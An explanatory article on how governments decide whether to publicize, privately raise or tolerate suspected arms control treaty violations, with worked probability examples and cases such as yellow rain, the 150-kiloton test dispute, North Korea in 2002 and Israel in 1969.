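# Whether to publicize, privately raise or quietly tolerate a suspected treaty violation

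## What does a state decide when it suspects a treaty violation?

Arms control treaties limit or ban certain weapons, or certain activities such as nuclear testing. The parties watch one another for cheating, and sometimes a satellite photograph, an intercepted signal or an agent's report reveals a possible violation, such as a radar in the wrong place or a missile that flies too far. The government with this information (the detecting state) then has to decide what to do about the government it suspects (the suspected state).

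A state that suspects a treaty violation has three basic options. It can publicize the suspicion by accusing the other state openly, in a speech, a published report or a leak that senior officials have approved. It can raise the matter privately, through ambassadors, between leaders, or in a commission that the treaty sets up for such questions. Or it can quietly tolerate the suspected breach, neither accusing nor penalizing the other state, and sometimes hiding the breach from others.

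Governments also use options that fall between these. A state may brief only a few allies, and so learn whether they find the evidence convincing before it commits itself. It may give the evidence in confidence to an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities and keeps much of what it finds secret. It may tell its own legislature under secrecy rules. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the yearly compliance report to Congress, has a public text and classified annexes, and some findings may appear only in the annexes. An authorized leak is more public. Newspapers report the charge while officials decline to comment, which leaves both governments some room to pretend that nothing has happened. As long as a government stays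 silent or complains only in private, it also risks an unauthorized leak, which would make the charge public without its consent.

### Why the choice falls to the detecting state

Most arms control treaties provide no equivalent of the police for a state that suspects a violation. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to restrict defenses against ballistic missiles, shows the usual arrangement. Under Article XII, each party checks the other with its own "national technical means of verification", which are the tools a state uses to monitor compliance from outside, mainly photographic satellites. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them.

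None of the American-Soviet treaties of the period defined the term, though they defined radars and missile types in minute detail. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study of verification from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, traces the omission to both sides. American negotiators did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems, and a partial list might have left the unlisted ones without protection. The Soviet Union, by the usual American account, would not recognize listening posts in third countries as legitimate. The vagueness suited both sides, but it means that in any later dispute one party holds the evidence of a violation and may be unwilling to describe how it was collected.

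The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential body where the parties could raise compliance questions. Under Article XIII, the commission could "consider" these questions, including ambiguous situations, and receive information that the parties supplied voluntarily. It had no power to rule on a charge or punish anyone.

Opinions of the commission's record differ sharply. According to the US government's introduction to the treaty text, in every case the United States raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the concern. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) quotes a US secretary of defense who called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". The first account probably fits the 1970s better than the 1980s. SIPRI judged that the commission had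 worked quite effectively in its first decade, but that the Reagan administration preferred to make accusations in public and so used the commission much less.

Treaties with many parties have more institutions for handling suspected violations, including review conferences, inspectorates and, as a last resort, the United Nations Security Council. But a government usually still has to bring the evidence and press the case, and five of the Council's members hold vetoes.

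### Suspicion, finding and material breach

Officials and newspapers use the word "violation" loosely, for situations that call for different responses. The U.S. Department of State reserves it for conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a binding obligation. When the department has reason to believe that a state may not have complied, but the facts or the law remain uncertain, it uses the term "compliance concern". In its 2025 report, for instance, it told Congress that the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but that it remained concerned about Burma's lack of openness about past nuclear work.

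A suspicion can dissolve in several ways on the road to a finding. SIPRI sorts alleged violations into six kinds:

1. deliberate breaches meant to gain a military advantage that the treaty was supposed to prevent;
2. acts that offend the spirit of a treaty without breaking its text;
3. unintended breaches, for example when subordinates ignore orders;
4. permitted acts that make verification harder;
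5. acts that look lawful under one reading of the treaty and unlawful under another;
6. cases in which the monitoring state has misread its evidence and nothing forbidden took place.

The same satellite picture might fit several of these. Only the first is cheating in the ordinary sense. The SIPRI publication reported no known case of it between the two superpowers up to 1985, but the Reagan administration flatly rejected that judgment.

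Even a firm finding can free the other party from the treaty only if the breach is material. To count as material under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a breach must unlawfully repudiate the treaty or violate a term essential to its aim. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may then suspend or end the agreement. In a treaty with many parties, the others must agree unanimously to end it, though a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

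The procedure is slow. The injured party notifies the others in writing and, except in cases of special urgency, waits at least three months. If someone objects, the parties look for a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, any of them can ask for a conciliation commission, which has a year from its formation to report and whose conclusions are not binding. A state that wants to act sooner may prefer to use the treaty's own withdrawal clause. The ABM Treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice, without proving a breach, if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk.

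A state can also respond to a violation while staying in the treaty. In 2023 the United States responded to what it called Russia's ongoing violations of New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by withholding data and notifications and refusing to host inspections. It kept to the treaty's central limits and, according to the U.S. Department of State, offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

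### Iklé's question: what comes after detection?

Early writing on arms control concentrated on how to detect violations. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Fred Iklé (1960) argued that detection would not be enough, because a potential violator who expects to be discovered will go ahead anyway unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, brought the argument to a wider public in the *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection—What?* (1961).

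Iklé distinguished four kinds of consequence. The first is the reaction of world opinion, in which he had little faith because the public forgets quickly. The second is the injured country's political reaction. He saw a role for political and economic sanctions, but expected them to impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also doubted that they would last, since the injured government often values other policies more than punishing something already done. The third is military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the treaty, with the injured state building what it had agreed not to build. The fourth is a military effort large enough to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

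A little arithmetic shows why the step from the third kind to the fourth matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that the other side both detects a violation and answers it, *G* the violator's gain if no answer comes, and *L* his loss, compared with honest compliance, if one does. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

Measures that only restore the balance make *L* zero, so a violator can expect to gain from cheating at any *p* below 1. Roberts quotes Iklé's version of the violator's reasoning, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Under the same formula, the less reliably a state responds, the larger the loss needed to deter cheating. If a state detects 90% of violations and answers all of them, the loss has to exceed one ninth of *G*. If it detects 90% but answers only a third of those, *p* falls to 0.3 and the loss has to be more than twice *G*. A later report,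 *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), built a fuller framework on the same two factors, the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the evader.

Iklé's consequences are separate from the three options. Publicizing a violation brings only the first kind of consequence, which he considers the weakest, unless the government takes further action. Even a private complaint can carry a serious threat.

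Later writers have mostly shared Iklé's pessimism. Roberts, rereading Iklé's article after forty years, counted many new tools, including specialized commissions, better-designed sanctions and a larger role for the Security Council. Yet he found few examples of states that had returned to compliance without a change of regime. He also noticed that a violation of a treaty with many parties may threaten only some of them, a difficulty that Iklé, writing in a world of two blocs, had largely passed over. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's.

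*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four cases: Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. Only the Soviet case ended in a peaceful resolution. Deterrence failed in all four, but that result means little, as Koch and colleagues partly concede, because they chose cases in which a violation had occurred. Their findings on motives are more informative. The likelihood of detection did not stop the Soviet Union from building its radar, because Soviet leaders expected an American response that they could live with. This is almost exactly Iklé's argument. In the other three cases, the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it.

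### Why the order of steps matters

A government that has said nothing can still raise a suspected violation in private later, and it can go public if the answers are unsatisfactory. Retreating from a public charge is much harder, because a leader who drops it looks either wrong or weak, and because other governments and legislators have by then taken their own positions.

A public accusation can be hard to withdraw, as the Reagan administration found in 1984. In January it sent Congress a list of alleged Soviet violations, the same week the president called for renewed negotiations. According to SIPRI, the administration played the charges down for most of that year while its appeals for talks grew more urgent. When it released a harsher report by an advisory committee, it added a disclaimer that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the report. But the administration's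 own official report, which reached Congress in February 1985, still contained all the original charges. A formal notice suspending or terminating a treaty is legally easier to withdraw. Under Article 68 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state may revoke such a notice at any time before it takes effect.

All this favors starting with a low-key response, and the U.S. Department of State says it seeks to address concerns through diplomatic engagement "whenever possible". But a private complaint permanently alerts the suspected state that someone has seen its activity, which lets it hide its work better. Waiting gives a violator time to finish. The detecting state may also lose a legal right by staying silent. Under Article 45 of the convention, a state that knows the facts and by its conduct acquiesces in the treaty's continued operation can no longer invoke the breach as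 a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. A private protest on the record would presumably make acquiescence harder to argue.

Late charges also raise questions about their timing. In February 2026 an American official told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020. The Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing* noted that the accusation came the same week the last American-Russian nuclear arms treaty expired, while Washington wanted Beijing in new negotiations. The Associated Press (2026) reported that a second official presented newly declassified details later that month, nearly six years after the alleged test. A delay that long makes it easy to dismiss a charge as a bargaining move, whatever the merits of the evidence.

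The choice affects five things, and a response that helps one often harms another. The violator may correct the problem, refuse to change or conceal the violation better. Other parties may be reassured by a firm response, or may learn that cheating is possible and begin to cheat themselves. The intelligence source may survive or be lost. An accusation can destroy domestic support for the treaty, but the public may lose trust in the government if it hides a violation that is later discovered. Allies may support the state or doubt its evidence.

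The United States found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983 and demanded its removal, in public and in private, until Moscow agreed in 1989 to dismantle it. Washington also complained about Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, first privately to Moscow and then publicly, but the missile was still in service when the treaty banning such missiles collapsed in 2019. In the 1980s, American officials knew a great deal about Pakistan's nuclear weapons program but largely kept quiet because they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the commitments in question were its assurances to Washington. No treaty limits AI training today, but under such a treaty, a government that suspected another of secretly training a model above the agreed limit would also have to decide whether to publicize the suspicion, raise it privately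 or tolerate the suspected violation.

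## How sure should a state be before it accuses?

A government that accuses another state of cheating is claiming that something happened, that the treaty forbids it, and that the other state did it on purpose. It can be wrong about each claim. If it is 80% sure of each, assuming the earlier ones are true, it is only about 51% sure of a deliberate violation (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Suppose American seismologists put a Soviet test at 170 kilotons. Seismic estimates are imprecise, so the true yield might still be 150. Even if it was 170, the designers may have misjudged their device, and the two governments had agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. In 1988 the Office of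 Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, compared the problem to policing a speed limit. Police don't ticket a driver for a radar reading of 58.7 mph in a 55 mph zone, which is equivalent to a 160-kiloton estimate under the treaty. By the same standard, the office thought, an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation had probably occurred.

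### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a government starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that another state is cheating. Its monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of the cases where a state is cheating and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 involve cheating, and 40 of those set off the alarm. The other 950 are innocent, and 95 of those set it off too. So only 40 of the 135 alarms are real:

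0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

A second, independent alarm with the same error rates leaves 32 guilty cases and 9.5 innocent ones, which raises the probability to about 77%.

The starting figure matters a great deal. Someone who begins at 20% reaches 67% after one alarm, while someone who begins at 1% reaches only 7%. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to judging whether marks on a frozen river are footprints, which depends partly on how thick the ice is and whether there is anything worth having on the far bank. Two honest analysts can therefore look at the same satellite picture and disagree about whether to accuse, because they disagree about what the suspected state stood to gain.

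In practice, alarms are often not independent. If two reports come from the same informant, or from the same faulty formula, an innocent state that sets off one will set off the other, and the probability stays at 30%. A government that watches for long enough will also get some false alarms by chance. The Office of Technology Assessment imagined twenty Soviet tests, all exactly at the legal limit, measured with the accuracy officials then usually quoted (within a factor of two, 95% of the time). The chance that at least one would register 225 kilotons or more was 92%.

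### The threshold for acting

How high the probability must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the charge is correct, *G* for the gain from a correct accusation and *L* for the loss from a wrong one, both compared with saying nothing. Accusing is worthwhile on average when *p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

A public charge might bring a gain of 2 if correct and a loss of 3 if wrong, so it is better than silence only when the probability of a violation is above 60%. A private question might bring a gain of 1 if the suspicion is correct and a loss of only 0.25 if it is wrong, so it is better than silence above 20%. With these values, a public charge becomes better than a private question at about 73%. In the example, one alarm (30%) would justify asking in confidence but not accusing in public, and two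 independent alarms (77%) would justify either.

Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, suggests a similar rule based on legal standards of proof. A "preponderance of evidence", the test in civil cases, may be enough for a government to voice concern or ask for an inspection. If it wants other governments to impose sanctions, its evidence should come close to what a criminal court would require.

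### Yellow rain

Tucker drew this rule from a charge that went badly wrong. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins made by fungi as weapons in Southeast Asia. If true, this violated the 1972 convention banning biological and toxin weapons. The Carter administration had already complained privately to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union about chemical attacks, and had published its evidence in 1980 after all three rejected the complaint. Haig added the claim about toxins, citing refugees' testimony, yellow-spotted leaves they had handed in, and laboratory reports of fungal toxins called trichothecenes.

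In January 1982, a British government scientist examined the spots under a microscope and saw that they were mostly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how Meselson and two bee specialists later watched wild honeybees in Thailand, flying too high to be easily seen, cover an acre or more with yellow feces that looked just like the samples. Villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had made the same mistake in 1976, and some had also thought aircraft were spraying poison. Chinese scientists published the explanation in 1977, but Western investigators did not learn of it until 1983.

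The other evidence was weaker than its quantity suggested. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps, both run by former officers of the defeated anti-communist army. A US Army team interviewed only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks or been exposed to them, and asked them leading questions. Starting in 1983, a more careful American team re-interviewed some of the witnesses, and several changed their stories, including a man who had earlier claimed to have seen attacks.

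Almost all the toxin findings came from a single university laboratory. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. The university laboratory reported the toxins in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from supposed victims. But according to a 1987 report by a US military medical intelligence analyst, it also found them in 24 of 146 controls, or about 16%. On those figures, a positive result would little more than double the odds of an attack, while an alarm in the example above multiplies them by eight.

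The accusation damaged the United States' credibility, and the government found it hard to drop. Officials said they had compelling secret evidence but would not release it, and outside experts declined to take their word. In November 1985 the government's own field team cabled Washington that the information from Laos was "too incomplete or implausible on which to base conclusions". The government did not publish this assessment. The administration repeated the charge in its 1987 report to Congress (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987).

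Meselson was the leading critic of the charge, so he is not a neutral witness. Tucker, writing in 2001, still considered the case a mystery. He noted that some American analysts stood by their conclusion and that the attackers might have used another, unidentified chemical, which can't be ruled out. But very little evidence remains for Haig's specific claim that yellow rain was a toxin weapon.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

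In the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, the explosions were certainly real, and the argument was about how to convert seismic waves into kilotons. Seismologists used a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *c*,

where *M* is the measured magnitude, *q* is the yield, *A* and *B* are constants worked out from past explosions, and *c* corrects for the geology of the test site. The constants came mainly from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The older, colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. If *c* is too small, the formula overstates the yield. Because the scale is logarithmic, it overstates every yield by the same factor, so ten apparent violations may be only one error repeated ten times.

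The United States had known about the problem since the 1960s. When it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 an official scientific panel accepted that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. But van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to make sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests. This reduced the risk of missing a violation but increased the risk of a false charge. The Carter administration had protested to Moscow in private. From 1981 until 1990, its successors repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

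Some officials also treated uncertainty as if it were evidence of guilt. The Department of Defense told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. But the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and that three such tests in a row had about one chance in 64,000 of all doing so. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency testified that the government could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling a violation likely.

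Not everyone accepted the seismologists' case. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Carter administration adopted the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and within a year the Soviet Union was testing at levels that again looked far too high. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) offers a more innocent explanation for the increase. The Soviet Union had moved its larger tests from an Arctic island to Kazakhstan, and it may have raised the yields in steps to see how badly they shook a nearby city. The federation lobbied for arms control, but a fuller set of tests plotted by two seismologists did show a gradual rise over three years.

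Washington gradually backed away from the charge. The 1990 compliance report said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Van der Vink and Paine, who favored a complete test ban, blame the dispute for years of delay in negotiating one, though they also argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted the delay. More directly, the dispute delayed an exchange of data that would have settled the correction. The treaty provided for each side to give the other the true yields of some past tests, but only after ratification, and the United States refused to ratify until verification improved. The exchange did not take place until 1988.

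That year, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans demonstrate their preferred method, which used a cable buried close to the bomb. The cable measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty. The department was probably right, but the United States had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

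### North Korea, 2002

The third accusation was partly correct. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had frozen its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In the late 1990s American intelligence picked up signs that North Korea was also buying equipment for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. By September 2002, after a sharp increase in the purchases, analysts had concluded that the country was working toward production. In October a US diplomat, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang.

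Washington then persuaded its partners to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor, which gave it plutonium for weapons.

US intelligence agencies had strong evidence of North Korea's purchases but weak evidence of what it had done with them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* (2007), the CIA reported in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough material for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. By 2007 the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire enrichment technology, but some had only moderate confidence that it was still trying. Senator Jack Reed, in *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms*, complained that a "very costly decision"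 had led to a fourfold increase in North Korea's nuclear weapons.

Then, in November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. One of them, Hecker (2010), reported that it had recently been completed and held 2,000 centrifuges. He later wrote that he was not surprised the program existed, but was stunned by its size and sophistication.

The discovery supports the suspicion of 2002, but not the claim that a production plant was then under construction. No one can say how many weapons North Korea would have built if Kelly had handled the matter differently. Kelly made his charge in a closed meeting, which in the example above would be the less harmful option. It became harmful because the United States followed it with a penalty that ended the restraints on plutonium, a danger it understood much better than the enrichment program.

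### The case against waiting

A high standard of proof also has drawbacks. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official whom Tucker quotes on yellow rain, argued that "the world is not a courtroom". He thought that waiting for scientific proof would have left thousands of possible victims at risk, and that rigid standards would mean violators were never punished.

The probability example supports part of this argument, since it shows that better concealment makes a violator safer from a government that waits for certainty. A government that insists on 95% certainty would need three independent alarms. Even with an 80% detection rate, only about half of real violators would set off three alarms in three checks. If a violator hides well enough to cut the detection rate to 30%, it sets off fewer alarms, and each one is weaker evidence because false alarms are as common as before. Two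 alarms would then raise the probability of a violation to only about 32%.

More intelligence may not help at all if the treaty is vague. The Reagan administration's list of January 1984 contained seven charges. The Federation of American Scientists examined five of them, including the tests and the radar at Krasnoyarsk, and concluded that Washington could prove few, if any. The other three concerned SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range weapons:

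- **A second new missile.** Each side could have one new type of intercontinental missile, and "new" meant a difference of more than 5% in size, weight or payload from an existing type. The Soviet Union called its SS-25 an update of a 1960s missile, the SS-13. The United States had never collected complete data on the SS-13, so it could not prove that the difference exceeded 5%.
- **A banned missile.** The administration alleged that the Soviet Union had probably deployed the SS-16, while conceding that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous". The Defense Department had told a senator the year before that it did not believe the missiles were operational. The federation thought this the least important of the SALT charges.
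- **Coded test data.** The treaty banned encrypting the radio signals from missile tests if this impeded verification, but did not specify which signals mattered. Moscow offered to discuss the matter if the Americans named the ones they needed. Washington replied that the Soviets already knew. The federation thought the United States was probably justified in alleging a violation here, but that Moscow could honestly disagree.

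The federation recommended private negotiation, "not public condemnations". It also argued that none of the alleged violations threatened American security as much as losing the treaties would. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, disagreed. He told Time, in *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, that if one side keeps its commitments and the other doesn't, the result is unilateral disarmament.

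Adelman's argument is a good reason to raise doubtful cases early, but a weaker reason to raise them in public. The United States could name the signals it wanted left unencrypted without first proving that the Soviet Union was cheating. The federation pointed out that if Moscow was already encrypting those signals, naming them would reveal little and would pressure Moscow to stop.

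## When does exposing a violation protect a treaty, and when does it damage it?

Most theories of international cooperation treat exposure as good for a treaty. Other states can punish a violation once they know about it, and the prospect of punishment discourages cheating. Exposure also reassures states that comply but worry that others are secretly cheating. If they trust someone to report cheating, they have less reason to cheat first as a precaution.

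Public criticism can also influence the accused country's own citizens. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. They randomly varied whether the country kept the promise and whether foreign governments criticized it. Criticism increased support for compliance, mainly when the government had made some progress but fallen short. It had little effect when the government had done nothing, perhaps because respondents already disapproved. But the experiments measured voters' views on a climate pledge, which are a poor guide to how a government with a secret weapons program would react, and they did not cover third countries.

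### How exposure can spread cheating

The best-known argument against exposure is about third countries. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) argues that publicizing a violation can cause reactive violations, in which another state learns of the first breach and commits its own. It describes two ways this can happen, the pessimism mechanism and the threat mechanism.

Pessimism is a state's belief that cheating is common. A government that thinks nearly everyone complies will expect others to shun it if it cheats. If it learns that violations are common, it concludes that the stigma is milder than it had thought. The idea comes from sociology, where Moore and Tumin wrote in 1949 that a system of norms "may suffer more from knowledge of violations than from the violations themselves". The effect should be strongest when a treaty is new and its members are unsure how seriously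 others take it. Exposing another violation does not have this effect when everyone already assumes that cheating is widespread.

Exposing even one violation can damage a treaty if it makes other states feel threatened. A state that learns its neighbor is building a forbidden weapon may build one too, to defend itself, even if it values the treaty highly. This is a bigger problem for arms control than for human rights agreements, because a government that mistreats its own citizens usually poses little direct danger to other states.

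### The enforcer's game

Carnegie and Carson turn the argument into a game with three players. State A may break the rules. State E, the enforcer, can see what A does. State B cannot, and has to judge from what E publishes. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance determines whether A would gain a lot or a little from a violation. A then decides whether to violate.
2. If A violates, chance determines whether E can punish A heavily or only lightly. E learns this, and also how much A gains, so it knows whether A would give way.
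3. E either publicizes the violation, with evidence, or hides it.
4. If E publicizes, A can return to compliance and escape punishment, or continue and accept it.
5. B decides whether to violate. If E has publicized the violation, B knows what A did and whether it stopped. If E has said nothing, B can't tell whether A is innocent or E is hiding something.

E gains from every state that complies and is slightly worse off if it hides a violation. A values the rules to some extent and dislikes punishment, but it also wants the benefit of breaking them. B weighs the direct benefit of violating, plus the extra security of matching A's weapons if A has violated too, against the value it places on the rules.

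Suppose state E knows that state A is violating a treaty, and state B might violate it too if it found out. E publicizes the violation if A will give way under pressure, because B then sees that the danger has gone and has no need to arm. E also publicizes it if B would comply anyway, because hiding it would have a drawback and no benefit. E hides the violation only if A won't reverse course and B would respond to the news by violating the treaty itself.

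Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose B gains 1 from having the forbidden weapon, and another 4 if A has it too. Breaking the rules costs B 3. If E exposes a violation that A refuses to reverse, B can gain 5 at a cost of 3, so it violates. If B is sure that A is complying, it would gain only 1 at the same cost, so it complies. If E says nothing, B has to estimate the probability *h* of a hidden violation. It complies as long as 1 + 4*h* is less than 3, which means

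*h* < (3 − 1) / 4 = 50%.

These values meet the conditions Carnegie and Carson set for their main result. The example also shows why silence can stop working. Suppose 100 states are in A's position. At first, B believes that E reports every violation it finds. B therefore takes E's silence to mean that A is innocent, and B's suspicion is zero.

Now suppose B learns that E hides the violations it can't reverse. B thinks that 40 of the 100 states would cheat and that E could make half of those stop. E would then expose 20 violators and hide the other 20. When E says nothing, the state is one of those 20 or one of the 60 innocent ones, so B puts the chance of a hidden violation at 20 in 80, or 25%, and still complies.

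Then some of the hidden cases come to light, and B now thinks that 60 of the 100 would cheat and that E could stop only a quarter of them. That leaves 45 hidden violations and 40 innocent states, so B's suspicion rises to 45 in 85, or about 53%. B arms itself, although A has done nothing wrong in 40 of those 85 cases.

E could avoid this by promising to report everything, but B would have little reason to believe the promise. Whenever E found a violation it couldn't reverse, hiding it would look better than prompting another violation. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organization with less freedom to stay silent might be more credible. But it would also expose irreversible violations, including those whose exposure leads others to cheat.

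Carnegie and Carson's formal game leaves out the pessimism mechanism because it assumes, for simplicity, that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply. In the example, B loses 3 by breaking the rules whether or not A has broken them, so exposure affects B's choice only through the threat from A's weapons. Pessimism could be added by letting exposure reduce this loss. If the loss fell from 3 to 2, B would violate for a security gain of just over 1, instead of just over 2. If it fell below 1, B would violate even if A posed no threat to it. The mathematics therefore supports the threat mechanism, while the case for pessimism depends on the sociology and the historical documents.

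### Thirteen nuclear programs

Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on thirteen secret nuclear weapons programs that were active after 1967. They asked whether American officials thought each program could be reversed and whether other states would respond with programs of their own. They also considered how well established the norm against new nuclear powers was at the time. Some of the states, including Israel and India, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so "violation" here means a breach of the wider norm.

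| | Officials expected a reversal | Officials did not expect a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk of reactive violations** | Publicized: Algeria, Libya | Publicized: Argentina, Brazil |
| **High risk of reactive violations** | Publicized: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Concealed: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990 |

All thirteen cases fit the prediction, but the test is weaker than that sounds. A simpler rule, that the United States hid every program it thought it could not stop, regardless of how other states might react, would predict eleven of the thirteen correctly, missing only Argentina and Brazil. Only those two cases therefore provide evidence that fear of reactive violations made the difference, and Carnegie and Carson describe the two neighbors' programs as closely linked. They also call Pakistan "overdetermined", meaning that other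 considerations, such as the war in Afghanistan, could explain the silence just as well.

Their definition of publicity is also broad. It includes not only official statements and authorized leaks but also confidential conversations with other governments or international organizations, so a state that quietly briefs one ally counts as having publicized the violation.

In 1975 the United States concluded that its ally South Korea was moving toward a nuclear bomb. US officials thought open criticism would be unwise, so they talked quietly to the countries that might supply nuclear equipment and leaked some information to newspapers. They also threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid and made loans for South Korea's nuclear industry conditional on its joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1976, South Korea had suspended the weapons program. Carnegie and Carson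 count this as a success for publicity, but the private threats may have been the main cause.

The government documents are better evidence of what officials believed. A 1975 CIA study recommended delaying "successive nuclear debuts" to reduce the momentum of proliferation. It argued that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, others would be responding to suspicion rather than certainty. A classified 1985 assessment suggested that the norm might become "psychologically harder to breach the longer it persists overtly unbroken". Both documents support the claim that American officials worried about pessimism, but neither shows that the officials were right.

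Carnegie and Carson considered other explanations, including that the United States might have been protecting its friends or trying to avoid looking powerless. They object that it also hid the programs of India and Iraq, which were not allies, and that it publicized the Argentine and Brazilian programs without expecting to stop them. Their objections are reasonable, though with so few cases it is hard to rule out a mixture of motives.

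### Israel, 1969

Israel is the clearest case of concealment. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of declassified American documents, dates Israel's first nuclear device to 1967. American officials realized only gradually how far the program had gone.

In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, was negotiating the sale of Phantom jets with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Israel had promised several times not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Warnke took this to mean that Israel would not have all the parts of a weapon. Rabin thought a country introduced a weapon only when it tested one or publicly acknowledged having it. The sale went ahead with each government keeping its own interpretation.

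Burr and Cohen (2014), in *Electronic Briefing Book No. 485*, describe the debate inside the new Nixon administration. In February 1969 Warnke warned the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, that Israel either had nuclear weapons or soon would. He recommended that the administration, starting with the president, press Israel hard. Laird pursued the matter, and in April the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a secret study. Kissinger left out the government's arms control agency, perhaps because he expected its director to side with Laird.

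The officials in the study agreed that Israel should join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stop work on weapons. The State Department wanted to start with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted to be tougher from the beginning. Their main leverage was the Phantoms, which the United States had sold but not yet delivered. In July the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, wrote that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

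Kissinger made the case for secrecy in his *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), which may never have reached Nixon in this form. He wrote that the United States wanted to prevent Israel from having nuclear weapons but could not control the program "and may not want to try to". He thought it might at least persuade Israel to keep its weapons secret, which would achieve much of what Washington wanted because the international consequences would begin only when the program became public.

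According to Ynetnews, he feared that public knowledge might lead to a Soviet nuclear commitment in the region. Other officials worried that Arab states would eventually seek their own bombs. Besides these fears of a direct threat, there were signs of pessimism about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was new and still before the US Senate. Carnegie and Carson quote a State Department paper warning that if Israel's capability became known, other technically advanced countries would be less likely to sign.

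Kissinger also saw that delivering the jets while ignoring the weapons would make the United States complicit and create "an indefensible record" for a government that claimed to oppose proliferation. The policy would also let Israel hint unmistakably that it had the weapons without breaking any promise.

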